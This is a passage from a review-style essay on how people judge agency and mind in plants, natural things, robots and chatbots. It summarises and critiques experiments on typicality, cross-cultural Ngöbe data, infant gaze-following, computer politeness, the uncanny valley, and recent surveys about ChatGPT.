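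Linguists study a narrower category with the same name. In "the cook sliced the bread with a knife", the cook's role is Agent and the knife's is Instrument. In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed that a prototypical Agent has several properties, such as acting deliberately and causing something to happen, and that other Agents have only some of them. But *Agency Drives Category Structure in Instrumental Events* notes that the structure of such roles has been hard to determine. Something also has a role only within a particular event, so if someone pushes the cook, the cook is still an agent but is not the Agent of the push.

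### How quickly people recognise living things

The experiments most similar to Rosch's are about life rather than agency. Participants see a series of words and decide as fast as they can whether each one names a living thing. If the category has better and worse examples, people should be faster to confirm the better ones and slower to reject nonliving things that resemble living ones.

*Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (Goldberg, 2001) reports three experiments of this kind, each with about 30 undergraduates. Young children tend to equate being alive with moving and to leave out plants, and Goldberg tested whether adults retain traces of this. Each student made 480 decisions, and the lists contained words of similar frequency and length.

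| Harder words | Easier words | Difference in speed | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (tulip, elm) | Animals (robin, tiger) | more than 50 ms | almost 10% |
| Non-living things that move (cloud, car) | Non-living things that do not (bed, coat) | about 20 ms | more than 4% |
| Natural things that move (ocean, blizzard) | Objects that do not (napkin, desk) | about 50 ms | more than 12% |

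Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, found the same pattern in undergraduates and then in university biology professors. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, the professors taught at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had been teaching for 25 years on average. Their gap between plants and animals was smaller than the students' but still present. They had as much trouble as the students with non-living things, possibly because biologists constantly think of plants as alive but rarely have to classify things like rivers as non-living.

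Goldberg and Thompson-Schill conclude that expert knowledge builds on childhood ideas without erasing them. The results do not support Scientific American's stronger claim that the professors tend to view plants as artifacts. People are also slow to confirm that a penguin is a bird, but that does not mean they think it is something else. Typicality could explain the results without any lasting influence from childhood ideas, if plants are poor examples of living things and oceans resemble living things more than napkins do.

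The size of the effect varies from person to person, and these differences are stable. Rissman and Liu (2025), in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, tested 169 English-speaking Americans twice. For each person, they calculated how much judgements about animals differed from judgements about plants. These scores correlated at 0.87 between the two sessions. Scores comparing natural things, such as caves and oceans, with artifacts, such as slippers and bicycles, correlated at 0.84. The scores also predicted attitudes, such as whether participants believed humans have a right to extract natural resources.

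With correlations this high, differences between people in the plant effect cannot be mostly noise. The correlations also make it harder to appeal to a single everyday concept, because the same plant can be a much poorer example of a living thing for one person than for another.

All of this is evidence about life, and people can be sure that a tulip is alive without thinking that it acts toward goals. The term "animacy" tends to hide this difference. *Quantifying semantic animacy* (2016) concludes from work in two languages that animacy is a continuous aspect of a word's meaning. *Ignored in sight, out of mind*, an essay on how people perceive plants, instead treats animacy as binary, defining it as being alive and capable of intentional, goal-oriented movement. To most people, a tulip meets only the first half of that definition. Raters who have both halves in mind may therefore give it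 a middling score even if they are sure that it is alive and that it does not pursue goals.

Most research on agency has concerned humans. *Do (We Think That) Plants Have Agency?* reviews the research on whether people think plants have it. Its examples of possible agents include an erupting volcano and a vine wedging itself between two pieces of wood. The review finds that cultures and languages differ substantially in whether they extend agency to plants, but that nobody knows whether universal biases lie behind these differences.

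### An "agent" category that prompts attributions of feeling

Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, proposed that people sort things into agents and non-agents quickly and automatically, using a few simple cues: eyes, distinctive motion and interaction with other things. People categorize anything that displays these cues as an agent, which inclines them to credit it with feelings. They can override this inclination. Someone who sees a triangle flee across a screen may feel inclined to call it frightened while knowing that it has no mind.

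Arico and colleagues tested the model by asking people to decide as fast as possible whether various things feel pain, happiness or anger. They reasoned that if a thing triggers the category, people are inclined to attribute feelings to it, and overcoming that inclination to deny it feelings takes time. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports that participants attributed feelings to insects more often than to plants, vehicles or moving natural things. They were also slower to deny feelings to insects and plants than to vehicles and moving natural things.

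The slow answers for insects fit the model, but those for plants are harder for it to explain, because plants have no eyes and most of them do not visibly move or interact. Perhaps people are slower with plants in general, as they are when deciding whether a tulip is alive. If so, insects could also be slower partly because they are alive rather than because they are agents. The comparison with vehicles cannot separate the two explanations, since cars are not alive either.

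Björnsson and Shepherd argue that participants who took longer to deny that something feels pain still denied it, so the delay reveals little about their considered opinions. Arico and two co-authors studied such opinions in a follow-up, where fewer people agreed that a simple robot "saw green" than that it "detected green". The researchers attributed the difference to a widely held belief that robots have no minds. The philosopher Justin Sytsma objected that the design had confounds. When he controlled for them, agreement that the robot saw the object was around 50 percent.

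Björnsson and Shepherd tested whether the way a machine makes decisions affects how conscious people think it is. Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person. In one version, its mechanisms were deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same behaviour. In the other, the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Participants rated their agreement that the machine had a conscious mental life on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one.

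The statement's mention of conscious decisions might have explained the difference, but the difference remained when the researchers removed that phrase (2.71 against 3.98). Telling people that scientists could predict and control the machine had no significant effect on how much consciousness they attributed to it. In a third experiment, determinism also lowered ratings of the machine's free will, deliberation, moral knowledge and responsibility, and these ratings were positively correlated with ratings of its consciousness.

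So judgements about agency can influence considered judgements about consciousness, though "agency" here means free and responsible choice, which is far more than having eyes and moving in a distinctive way. Answers also varied widely around the average of 4.17. Their standard deviation was 1.95, about what it would be if every answer from 1 to 7 were equally common.

The model does not require some things to be more typical agents than others. Eyes, motion and interaction could make a thing look more or less like an agent, or they could trigger an all-or-nothing judgment. Longer reaction times fit both versions, because overriding an all-or-nothing judgment would also take time.

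### Gao and Tang's ladder

Tao Gao, whose chasing experiments measured how well people detect pursuit, and Ning Tang have ranked four signs of agency. From lowest to highest, they are rapid motion, self-propelled motion, motion that maximises utility, and intentional commitment. Motion maximises utility when it gets the mover as much as possible of what it values, after subtracting the effort of getting it. Intentional commitment means staying with a chosen goal even after another has become more attractive.

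Something can reach one step of the ladder without reaching all the steps below it. A tortoise that heads straight for a lettuce propels itself along an efficient path without moving rapidly. The infants tested by Biro and colleagues seemed to attribute a goal to a circle that did not propel itself. These cases don't fit the image of a ladder, which suggests degrees of a single property, such as strength, where anyone who can lift 50 kilograms can also lift 20.

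The top two steps can even conflict. Suppose someone sets out for a café 100 metres away rather than an equally good one 120 metres away in the opposite direction. After 20 metres, a closed road adds 100 metres to the route. The chosen café is now 180 metres away and the other 140. Someone who simply maximises utility turns round. Someone who is committed to the first café carries on, and an observer who looks only for efficiency will think the behaviour less purposeful than before. (One could restore the agreement by counting the trouble of changing one's mind as a cost, but then almost any stubbornness would maximise utility.)

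The ladder makes more sense as a ranking of how much an observer needs to see. An observer can see speed almost at once, and a self-propelled turn takes a moment longer. To judge whether a path is efficient, the observer must also consider the surroundings and the likely goal. Commitment shows only when circumstances change and the agent could reasonably have switched. On this reading, the ladder covers several concepts. The lower two steps concern animacy, the third concerns goal-directedness, and commitment comes closer to the planning and self-control that the mind surveys group under agency.

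These concepts might still contribute to a single impression. Researchers could test this by varying the four signs independently and measuring whether each one raises the same judgement. They would probably find exceptions, because obstacles can affect impressions of animacy and goal-directedness in opposite ways.

### Ngöbe and American adults

Most participants in these studies were American, and people elsewhere may have different ideas of what makes a good example of an agent. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García, 2017) compared students at an American university with adults from the Ngöbe, an indigenous people of Panama. The main Ngöbe community in the research has about 600 members, who live on a forested Caribbean island and get much of their food from fishing and crops grown among trees.

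In the larger of two experiments, 24 Ngöbe adults and 35 students ranked 14 things, shown in photographs, by their capacity for memory, communication, morality, hunger, pain and fear. They could rank things equally and leave out any they thought lacked the capacity. The percentages below are how often participants included each kind of thing, averaged over the six capacities.

| Kind of thing | Ngöbe adults | American students |
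|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 70% | 39% |
| Sun, ocean and rocks | 31% | 4% |
| Robot and computer | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | 7% | 0% |

The two groups agreed about humans, animals and the bag, and disagreed about the cases in between. The Ngöbe participants included the robot and computer less often than the students did, so they were not more generous in every case. This difference was only just significant, but it was larger for memory, communication and morality, where the students included the machines 40 percent of the time and the Ngöbe adults 17 percent.

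The groups differed even more about what is alive. Among the Ngöbe participants, 96 percent called the ocean alive and 88 percent called the sun alive, compared with 14 and 20 percent of the students. The students usually treated people, animals and plants as equally alive and everything else as not alive. The Ngöbe participants ranked some things as more alive than others, and half of them ranked the sun and ocean above everything else, including people.

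Most of the students did not rank a dog as more alive than a lettuce, although they could have. But other American students hesitate over whether plants are alive when they have to answer quickly. These students seem to treat "living thing" like "bird", as a category with a sharp boundary but better and worse examples.

ojalehto and colleagues argue that the Ngöbe have a different concept of an agent, as something that interacts with other things in a directed way. Many researchers have instead assumed that people who credit the ocean with thoughts are stretching an ordinary concept of mind. The evidence for a different concept includes the reasons participants gave in the smaller experiment, which had 11 people in each group. The students more often used humans as the standard or placed things on a scale, for instance by saying that plants feel emotion only in "a different sense". They placed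 things on a scale about 6.2 times per hundred words, and the Ngöbe participants 2.7 times. Ngöbe participants more often mentioned needs, purposes and directed change (4.3 times per hundred words against 0.9). Many took a dog's bark as enough evidence that it communicates, whereas students often wanted to know whether the dog intended to convey a message.

The students' remarks are perhaps the closest thing to direct evidence that people grade agents by how much they resemble a best example, a human being. But the remarks come from very few people, and the difference between the groups suggests that this way of thinking is partly cultural.

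ojalehto and colleagues also tried rewording the questions. Half of the participants in the larger experiment heard versions that mentioned something to which the capacity relates, such as hunger "for food or nutrients" instead of plain hunger. This raised the proportion of things that the Ngöbe adults included from 46 to 60 percent and made no difference to the students. The researchers take this as support for a concept based on relations. But the new wording significantly raised the figures for the robot, the computer and the tote bag, as well as for the sun, ocean and rocks, while the rise for plants was not significant. An idea of agency centred on nature should have favoured plants over bags, so the longer questions may partly have encouraged people to say yes.

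Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to look for shared patterns of ranking, without including participants' group membership. Two patterns fit the data best. In one, machines ranked above plants and natural forces for capacities such as memory, and in the other they ranked below them. The model assigned 31 of the 35 students to the first pattern and 14 of the 22 Ngöbe participants to the second. The other eight Ngöbe participants were less likely to live by subsistence work and less likely to name Ngöbere as their main language. More of them had also heard the original wording of the questions, so the split does not reflect way of life alone. Still, views of what counts as an agent evidently vary within a small community as well as between cultures.

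### Whether typicality explains the middling scores

The two groups disagreed about plants. Pooling their answers would give an inclusion rate of 52 percent, which mostly reflects this disagreement and describes neither group, even though it makes plants look like borderline agents.

The students' own figure of 39 percent, by contrast, averages over capacities that they granted to plants and capacities that they denied them. The standard deviation between students was 22 percentage points. It would have been about 49 if 39 percent of the students had included plants for every capacity and the rest for none. With so small a spread, at least two thirds of the students must have included plants in some rankings and left them out of others.

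Nobody asked the students whether plants are agents or whether hunger is relevant to agency, so a student who says plants have hunger but not morality may have no overall opinion about plants as agents, or may think hunger has nothing to do with agency.

Some judgements about agency also divide things into groups rather than ranking them. In *Exceptionalist Naturalism*, Turri told participants that the whole causal history of the world was leading inevitably to a particular bet or donation. They then rated whether the one making it could still do otherwise. The median answer was 5 out of 7 for a person and 2 for a computer. Across several experiments, people treated other animals, but not computers, robots, plants or balls, much like humans in this respect. If resemblance to a human governed this judgement, one would expect ratings to decline gradually from people through other animals to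 plants and machines.

There is therefore strong evidence that typicality affects judgements of what is alive, but much weaker evidence that it organises the concept of an agent. People in both cultures agree about the clear cases at either end and give mixed answers about those in between. A concept with better and worse examples would produce this pattern, but so would several sharper concepts, such as being alive, pursuing a goal and being able to choose, if people switched between them depending on the question. The second explanation better accounts for judgements about plants, because most American students firmly class plants as living things, while participants in Turri's experiments denied that plants could do anything other than what they do.

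Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people to rate how good an example of an agent each thing is, say separately whether it is an agent at all, and rate its individual capacities. Participants could answer "don't know" and would return for a second session some weeks later. If typicality organises the concept, people should give most things in the middle a stable, middling overall rating, largely agree about them, and be quicker to confirm that something is an agent the higher its rating. If the scores come from several sharper concepts, the overall ratings should shift when researchers change the phrase used for "agent", while the answers about each capacity stay the same.

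## How people judge robots, 1996 to 2022

In most of the surveys described so far, a robot was one item on a list, and participants judged it from a photograph or a few lines of text. Other researchers have let people watch a machine at work or deal with it directly, and recorded what they did as well as what they said. People's behaviour often conflicts with their stated opinions.

### Infants and children

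A robot that starts to move by itself looks like an object but moves like an animal. In *Infants' Concept of Animacy*, Poulin-Dubois and colleagues (1996) tested infants' reactions to this combination in three experiments. In the first, 12-month-olds showed more negative emotion when a small robot moved by itself than they did during a baseline period. They showed no such increase when a human stranger moved. In the second, the robot moved when the mother told it to, and infants of nine and 12 months reacted similarly.

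The third experiment tested whether the infants were only reacting to the odd sight of their mother giving orders to a machine. It compared a robot that obeyed commands with a stranger who obeyed them, and 12-month-olds became more attentive only with the robot. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues concluded that by nine months, infants use motion to tell animate from inanimate things.

An infant could find it strange that an object of this kind moves at all and still expect it to keep heading for the same toy, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that five-month-olds attribute a goal to a self-propelled box. Negative emotion is also an imprecise measure, since an unfamiliar machine that suddenly starts moving may frighten an infant whatever the infant takes it to be.

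Infants respond differently to a robot after seeing how it interacts with people. Somanader (2011) describes an earlier study in which infants were surprised to see a person talk to a robot, unless they had already seen the robot respond to someone. Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues studied this in *"Social" Robots Are Psychological Agents for Infants* (2010), with 64 infants aged 18 months and a metallic humanoid robot 50 centimetres tall.

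Each infant watched one of four scenes between the robot and an adult for under two minutes. In the social scene, the robot answered questions with gestures, and the two copied each other's arm movements. A hidden operator timed the robot's part. Two other groups saw a recording of the same robot movements, with the adult either sitting still or performing her own actions in reverse order, so that her movements no longer matched the robot's. In the fourth scene, the adult acted and the robot did nothing. The adult then left, and the robot turned its head four times toward one of two objects. Infants scored +1 for looking first at the object the robot turned toward and −1 for looking first at the other.

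| Scene the infant watched | Followed the robot's gaze at least once | Mean score (−4 to +4) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and adult interact | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moves, adult sits still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Robot and adult do not match | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Adult acts, robot does nothing | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

Only the infants who saw the interaction scored reliably above zero. Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that these infants treated the robot as a psychological agent that could see. The robot looked the same to all four groups, so its humanoid shape cannot explain the differences between them.

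The evidence that interaction matters more than movement is weaker. With only 16 infants in each group, the first two groups' mean scores are too close to tell apart, and the clearest contrast is with a robot that had not moved before the test. The effect is also small, because even the first group averaged little more than half a point out of four. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched videos of a person or a humanoid robot acting on an object, and the person's gaze affected their attention to the object more than the robot's did.

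Older children can say what they think a robot is. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* (Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois) notes that findings differ on the age at which children reliably sort things into living and non-living. According to the review in *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023), children and adolescents tend to see social robots as partly animate and partly inanimate. Adults who have to sort humans, animals and robots into two groups usually put humans and animals in one and robots in the other.

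Being "in between" could mean that a robot is a poor example of a living thing, or that people change their minds about it. Koban and Banks cite a study in which people thought of a machine as a companion during meaningful social interaction and as a tool when using it for a task.

### Politeness to computers

In an experiment published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had students take a lesson from a desktop computer with no face, body or voice. The computer gave them 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It then tested them on 12 questions, told each student they had answered eight correctly (the same eight for everyone), and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

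People usually rate a teacher more kindly when talking to the teacher than when talking to a third party. The students did the same with the computer. Those who answered on the machine that had taught them rated it 5.6 on average, while those who answered next door rated it 4.5. The program had avoided the word "I" and any suggestion that it had feelings.

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews this and related experiments. People applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them and responded to their "personalities". They also thought that a television set presented as a specialist provided better content than one presented as a generalist. Nass and Moon argue that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, meaning that a few social cues trigger a well-practised habit. They reject anthropomorphism, in the sense of a sincere belief that the computer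 has human characteristics, and participants said they held no such belief.

Someone who is polite to a computer might be thinking of the person who programmed it. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this possibility in two studies, reported in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. The 1994 result counts against it, because moving to the next room did not change who had written the program.

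People do not treat computers exactly as they treat each other. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did many more of the things that people do to establish a relationship.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the two original conditions. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) This time the average was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. The students of the 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, and had never used one that behaved socially.

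This explanation conflicts with the view of Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves, who argued that experience should make no difference because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially. However, the new result does not show that an effect once existed and then faded. The 1994 experiment had ten students in each condition, so it could easily have overestimated the effect or found one by chance. Heyselaar points out that people now assume computers are connected, so participants in the new study may have been polite on both machines. Their average ratings on both fit this suggestion, since they are close to the polite rating from 1994 rather than the franker one. But the Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the lesson more.

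### Three causes of anthropomorphism

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things. The first of its three causes is that people know far more about being human than about being anything else. So when they try to understand an unfamiliar thing, they first think of what they know about humans, especially if the thing looks or moves like a person.

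The other two are motives. The first is the need to predict and control what happens, which the theory calls effectance motivation. An unpredictable machine gives people a reason to look for an explanation, and they can find one by attributing wants and intentions to it. The second is the need for company. A lonely person has more to gain from finding a companion in an animal or a gadget.

Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?* describes evidence for this last cause. Lonelier people were more likely to assign human traits to things like Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up to turn it off. In follow-up experiments, researchers used films and other cues to make people feel lonely, which made them more likely to call animals sympathetic and considerate, and to believe in ghosts, angels or a god. The experiments support a causal effect, but for animals and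 spirits rather than machines. People look for sympathy and consideration in a friend, so loneliness may affect how kind something seems more than how capable of planning it seems.

The second cause is one reason politeness to computers might fade. People who know what a computer will do next have less need to think of it as a person.

### Mechanical and mental explanations

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues measured how people explain a robot's behaviour. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenes, each with three photographs of iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, grasping, pointing or looking at something. A slider under each scene ran between two sentences. One explained the behaviour mechanically, for example by calibration, and the other mentally, for example by curiosity. Participants moved the slider toward the sentence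 they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side, but participants tended to push the slider toward one end or the other. For most scenes, the standard deviation between participants was between 35 and 42. The maximum possible is about 50, which would occur if half the answers were 0 and half were 100. Average scores for individual scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16.

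The participants' personal averages were much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 15, so most people must have chosen mental explanations for some scenes and mechanical ones for others. Among the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what anyone thought about a particular scene. It combines definite judgements that varied with the scene and the person, and is not evidence that people saw iCub as half an agent.

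It is less clear what made a scene seem mental. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between scenes with and without other people. But they base this on a principal components analysis, which shows whether the same participants answered certain scenes alike, not whether everyone scored one kind of scene higher. Their averages suggest a difference, with a mean of 50 for the 13 scenes with a human figure and 35 for the other 21. This could be due to the human figures or to how the researchers worded the sentences for those scenes.

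The wording also affects the overall average. Fourteen philosophy graduates rated the draft sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs. A different set of sentences might have put the overall average above 50. There is also no human score to compare that average with, because participants in a trial version found mechanical explanations of a person's behaviour very strange. The questionnaire is more useful for comparing robots or people with each other. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a revised version for measuring differences between people.

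An earlier study by Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) did compare a robot with a person. As Marchesi and colleagues describe it, participants saw pictures and descriptions of either the robot or the person doing things such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one. They rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation. The ratings were very similar for the robot and the person, but participants were less confident about the robot.

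The 2022 review of 155 studies by Thellman and colleagues finds that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Socially interactive behaviour seems to affect the strength of this pattern. Attributions to robots also depend on the robot's appearance, behaviour and identity, and on the age and motivation of the person judging it, which broadly fits the three-factor theory. An effect of familiarity is harder to confirm. In the iCub study, people with experience of robots averaged 36.69 and the others 41.50, but the difference was not significant and the experienced group had only 17 people.

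### Unease at machines that feel

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they are almost human and suddenly seem disturbing. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. Many explanations concern appearance. Wang (2020) gives the example of humanlike eyes above a doll-like nose. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that the unease comes from the mind that people see in the machine, specifically from perceived experience rather than perceived agency.

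In their first experiment, 120 people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from the front, which showed its humanlike face, or from behind, which showed only wires and electrical parts. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the face reported more unease (1.77 against 1.32) and rated Kaspar's capacity to feel pain and fear higher (1.71 against 1.30). The two groups' ratings of its capacity for planning and self-control hardly differed (1.87 against 2.00). All these averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most people who saw the face were not very uneasy and were not inclined to think that Kaspar could feel.

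The second experiment removed appearance by having 45 people read about a supercomputer. Some read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, others that it could plan ahead and control itself, and the rest only that it was very powerful. Unease averaged 3.27 for the feeling computer, 1.36 for the planning one and 1.22 for the one that was only powerful. In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man. Unease averaged 2.88 for a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear, 1.98 for one who could not plan and 1.88 for one who was normal.

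Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and that exceptions in either direction disturb them. This would also explain why Kismet's modest agency score in the 2007 survey sounds unremarkable, since people are used to machines that do things. But a computer that gets hungry is a stranger idea than one that plans ahead, so the unease may come from strangeness in general rather than from feeling. The first experiment also compared only two views of one robot, too few to show an uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner note that monkeys react similarly to lifelike faces, so perceiving a mind is unlikely to be the only cause of the unease.

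Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described a new generation of robots to participants in four online experiments. Participants found robots that could feel the eeriest, as Gray and Wegner would predict, but they also found robots that could plan and control themselves eerier than robots that were just tools. The effect was weaker when the robots worked in nursing. Perceived experience disturbs people more than perceived agency does, but agency can disturb them more than the supercomputer results suggested.

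### Belief, habit and manner of speaking

Thellman and colleagues' review reports that studies based on what people say about robots sometimes conflict with studies based on people's behaviour or brain activity. One reason is that people can respond socially to a machine before thinking about what it is, whereas a questionnaire requires them to think about it. Another is that someone might grant that a robot perceives and remembers but deny that it has a "mind" because a factory made it or because it has no soul. Koban and Banks add that people may be embarrassed to admit that they have just treated a rudimentary computer as a companion.

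However, explicit and implicit measures sometimes agree. In one kind of implicit test, a robot looks toward one of two places, and researchers check whether the participant's attention follows its gaze. *Can the robot "see" what I see?* concludes from such a test that adults follow a robot's gaze depending on whether they attribute mental states to it.

Even if every measure agreed, that would not show whether people sincerely believe that the robot has goals and thoughts. They might instead be playing along, acting from habit or using the most convenient words. Pretence and figures of speech cannot explain why infants followed a robot's gaze, but habit might, if infants have learned that things that respond to people tend to turn toward something interesting.

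Politeness to computers looks most like habit, since people showed it while denying that the computer had a mind. It is also doubtful evidence that they saw the computer as an agent, because people are polite mainly to spare someone's feelings. The iCub scores could more plausibly reflect a belief that the robot has a mind, but a participant who picked "curiosity" over "calibration" may only have thought it the better description. A stronger test would be whether people who call iCub curious also expect it to examine a new object without being asked.

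Some people say outright that a robot has a mind. Koban and Banks reanalysed six studies with 967 people who had met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Participants rated Ray's capacities from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. In the largest study, with 410 Americans, 56 percent said yes. Across the six studies, each extra point for the capacity to feel multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, and each extra point for perceiving and acting multiplied them by 1.40. Ratings of social and moral capacities made no reliable difference. So at least some people mean these ratings literally, although participants may have adjusted their answers to make them consistent.

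A forced choice between yes and no may also exaggerate how many people have made up their minds. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, gave 66 Swedish speakers the option "I don't know", and 16 chose it. Three said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, and 47 said that robots lack genuine ones. This is far from Koban and Banks's 56 percent, but these participants had not just watched a robot perform, and the question was about thoughts and intentions rather than a mind.

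The 66 participants were less dismissive of robots in general, including future ones. Thirty-four said that robots cannot have thoughts and intentions, 12 said that they can, and 20 did not know. After considering 15 statements about thinking, including one on whether it requires a nervous system, 60 gave the same answer as before.

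## How people judge chatbots and language models, 2022 to 2026

A chatbot has no face and does not move, so it lacks the cues that make a triangle look alive or a robot look attentive. If people see it as an agent, they must be relying on what it writes or what they have heard about it. Many participants also already use chatbots, unlike the robots in most experiments.

Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, recounts how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought legal representation for it. Few if any experts agreed. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and psychologists have since asked thousands of people what they think such systems can do and feel.

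### Fourteen AI systems and twelve other things

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). Their 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated 13 of 26 entities, so about 490 people rated each one. Fourteen entities were AI systems, and the other 12 included a rock, a river, several animals, a corporation and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then answered eight questions about it on scales from 0 to 100.

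Two of the questions measured perceived agency by asking how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more measured perceived experience by asking about pain and pleasure. Another two measured what the researchers call moral agency by asking participants to rate how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The last two asked how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

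The AI systems' average agency scores ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock averaged 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. Every AI system scored above a hard drive and below an ant. Five of the AI systems did not differ reliably from the chicken, the lowest-scoring animal. Cicero also did not differ reliably from a human toddler.

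Experience scores were much lower, ranging from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, still far below the ant's score. Participants considered ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

Scores for moral agency were higher and more varied. In this table, "similar" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| AI system | Perceived agency | Moral agency |
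|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Between a hard drive and a chicken | Similar to a crab |
| AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go | Similar to a chicken | Similar to a chicken |
| ChatGPT | Between a hard drive and a chicken | Similar to a cat |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | Similar to a chicken | Similar to a chimpanzee |

The descriptions may have affected these rankings. Participants read that ants work together to build nests, transport food and defend their colony, which sounds like working toward goals. They read that chickens lay eggs and have social hierarchies. This could be why the ant scored higher than the chicken. Many participants were also unfamiliar with some of the AI systems, so they had little information about those beyond the picture and the two-sentence description.

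The low scores for the toddler and ChatGPT don't show that people think toddlers or ChatGPT have no goals. The same was true of the infant's low score in the 2007 survey.

The self-driving car averaged 54.58 for moral agency, well below a corporation or an adult human but above every other AI system. Perceived agency cannot be the main reason. Cicero scored highest of the AI systems in agency but above only the Roomba and AlphaZero in moral agency. Across the AI systems, ratings of agency and experience together accounted for 11 percent of the variation in moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about the harm each system could do. A car can kill someone, and a bad mental health chatbot can do serious psychological damage, while a program that plays board games is fairly harmless.

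When asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm a person, participants may simply have judged how bad the harm would be. Those who held the car responsible may also have had its manufacturer in mind. Ladak and colleagues consider this unlikely based on a supplementary analysis, but acknowledge that their questions cannot fully separate the car from its manufacturer. An average near the middle of the scale also does not show whether participants agreed about the car.

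### Why surveys disagree about ChatGPT

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports a very different ranking. The 529 participants rated ChatGPT higher than infants, animals and robots on a factor called Thinking, though not higher than adults. They rated it lower on Experience than everything else except robots.

The two studies agree about experience. They conflict about the rest only if thinking and agency are the same thing, and people seem to treat them differently. A chatbot that answers a difficult question gives its user obvious evidence of thinking but hardly any of self-control. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people rate language models on 40 capacities from 1 to 7. Reasoning, knowing and remembering fell into a "cognitive" group that averaged 4.60. Having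 intentions and free will fell into the same group as the emotions, and that group averaged 1.75. So someone could plausibly put ChatGPT above a dog for thinking and below it for agency.

The robot Kismet's position in the 2007 survey fits this explanation. Ladak and colleagues note that its agency score fell between those of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, far higher than any AI system ranked in their own study. The 2007 measure of agency included memory, communication and thought, which people readily grant to machines, while Ladak and colleagues' measure included only planning and self-control.

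Ratings may also depend on which entities participants compare. Someone who rates ChatGPT alongside Cicero and a self-driving car may give it a lower score because it seems passive next to them, but may find it clever next to an infant. This is probably the smaller influence, though, since a new set of comparisons would tend to raise or lower all the scores together rather than reverse the order of ChatGPT and the animals.

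Surveys about consciousness seem to conflict even more. In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming gave people a short explanation of consciousness and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. According to Shevlin, about two thirds gave an answer above zero, and Colombatto and Fleming concluded that most people are willing to attribute some form of conscious experience to language models. But when Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans, only 10 percent said that ChatGPT was sentient.

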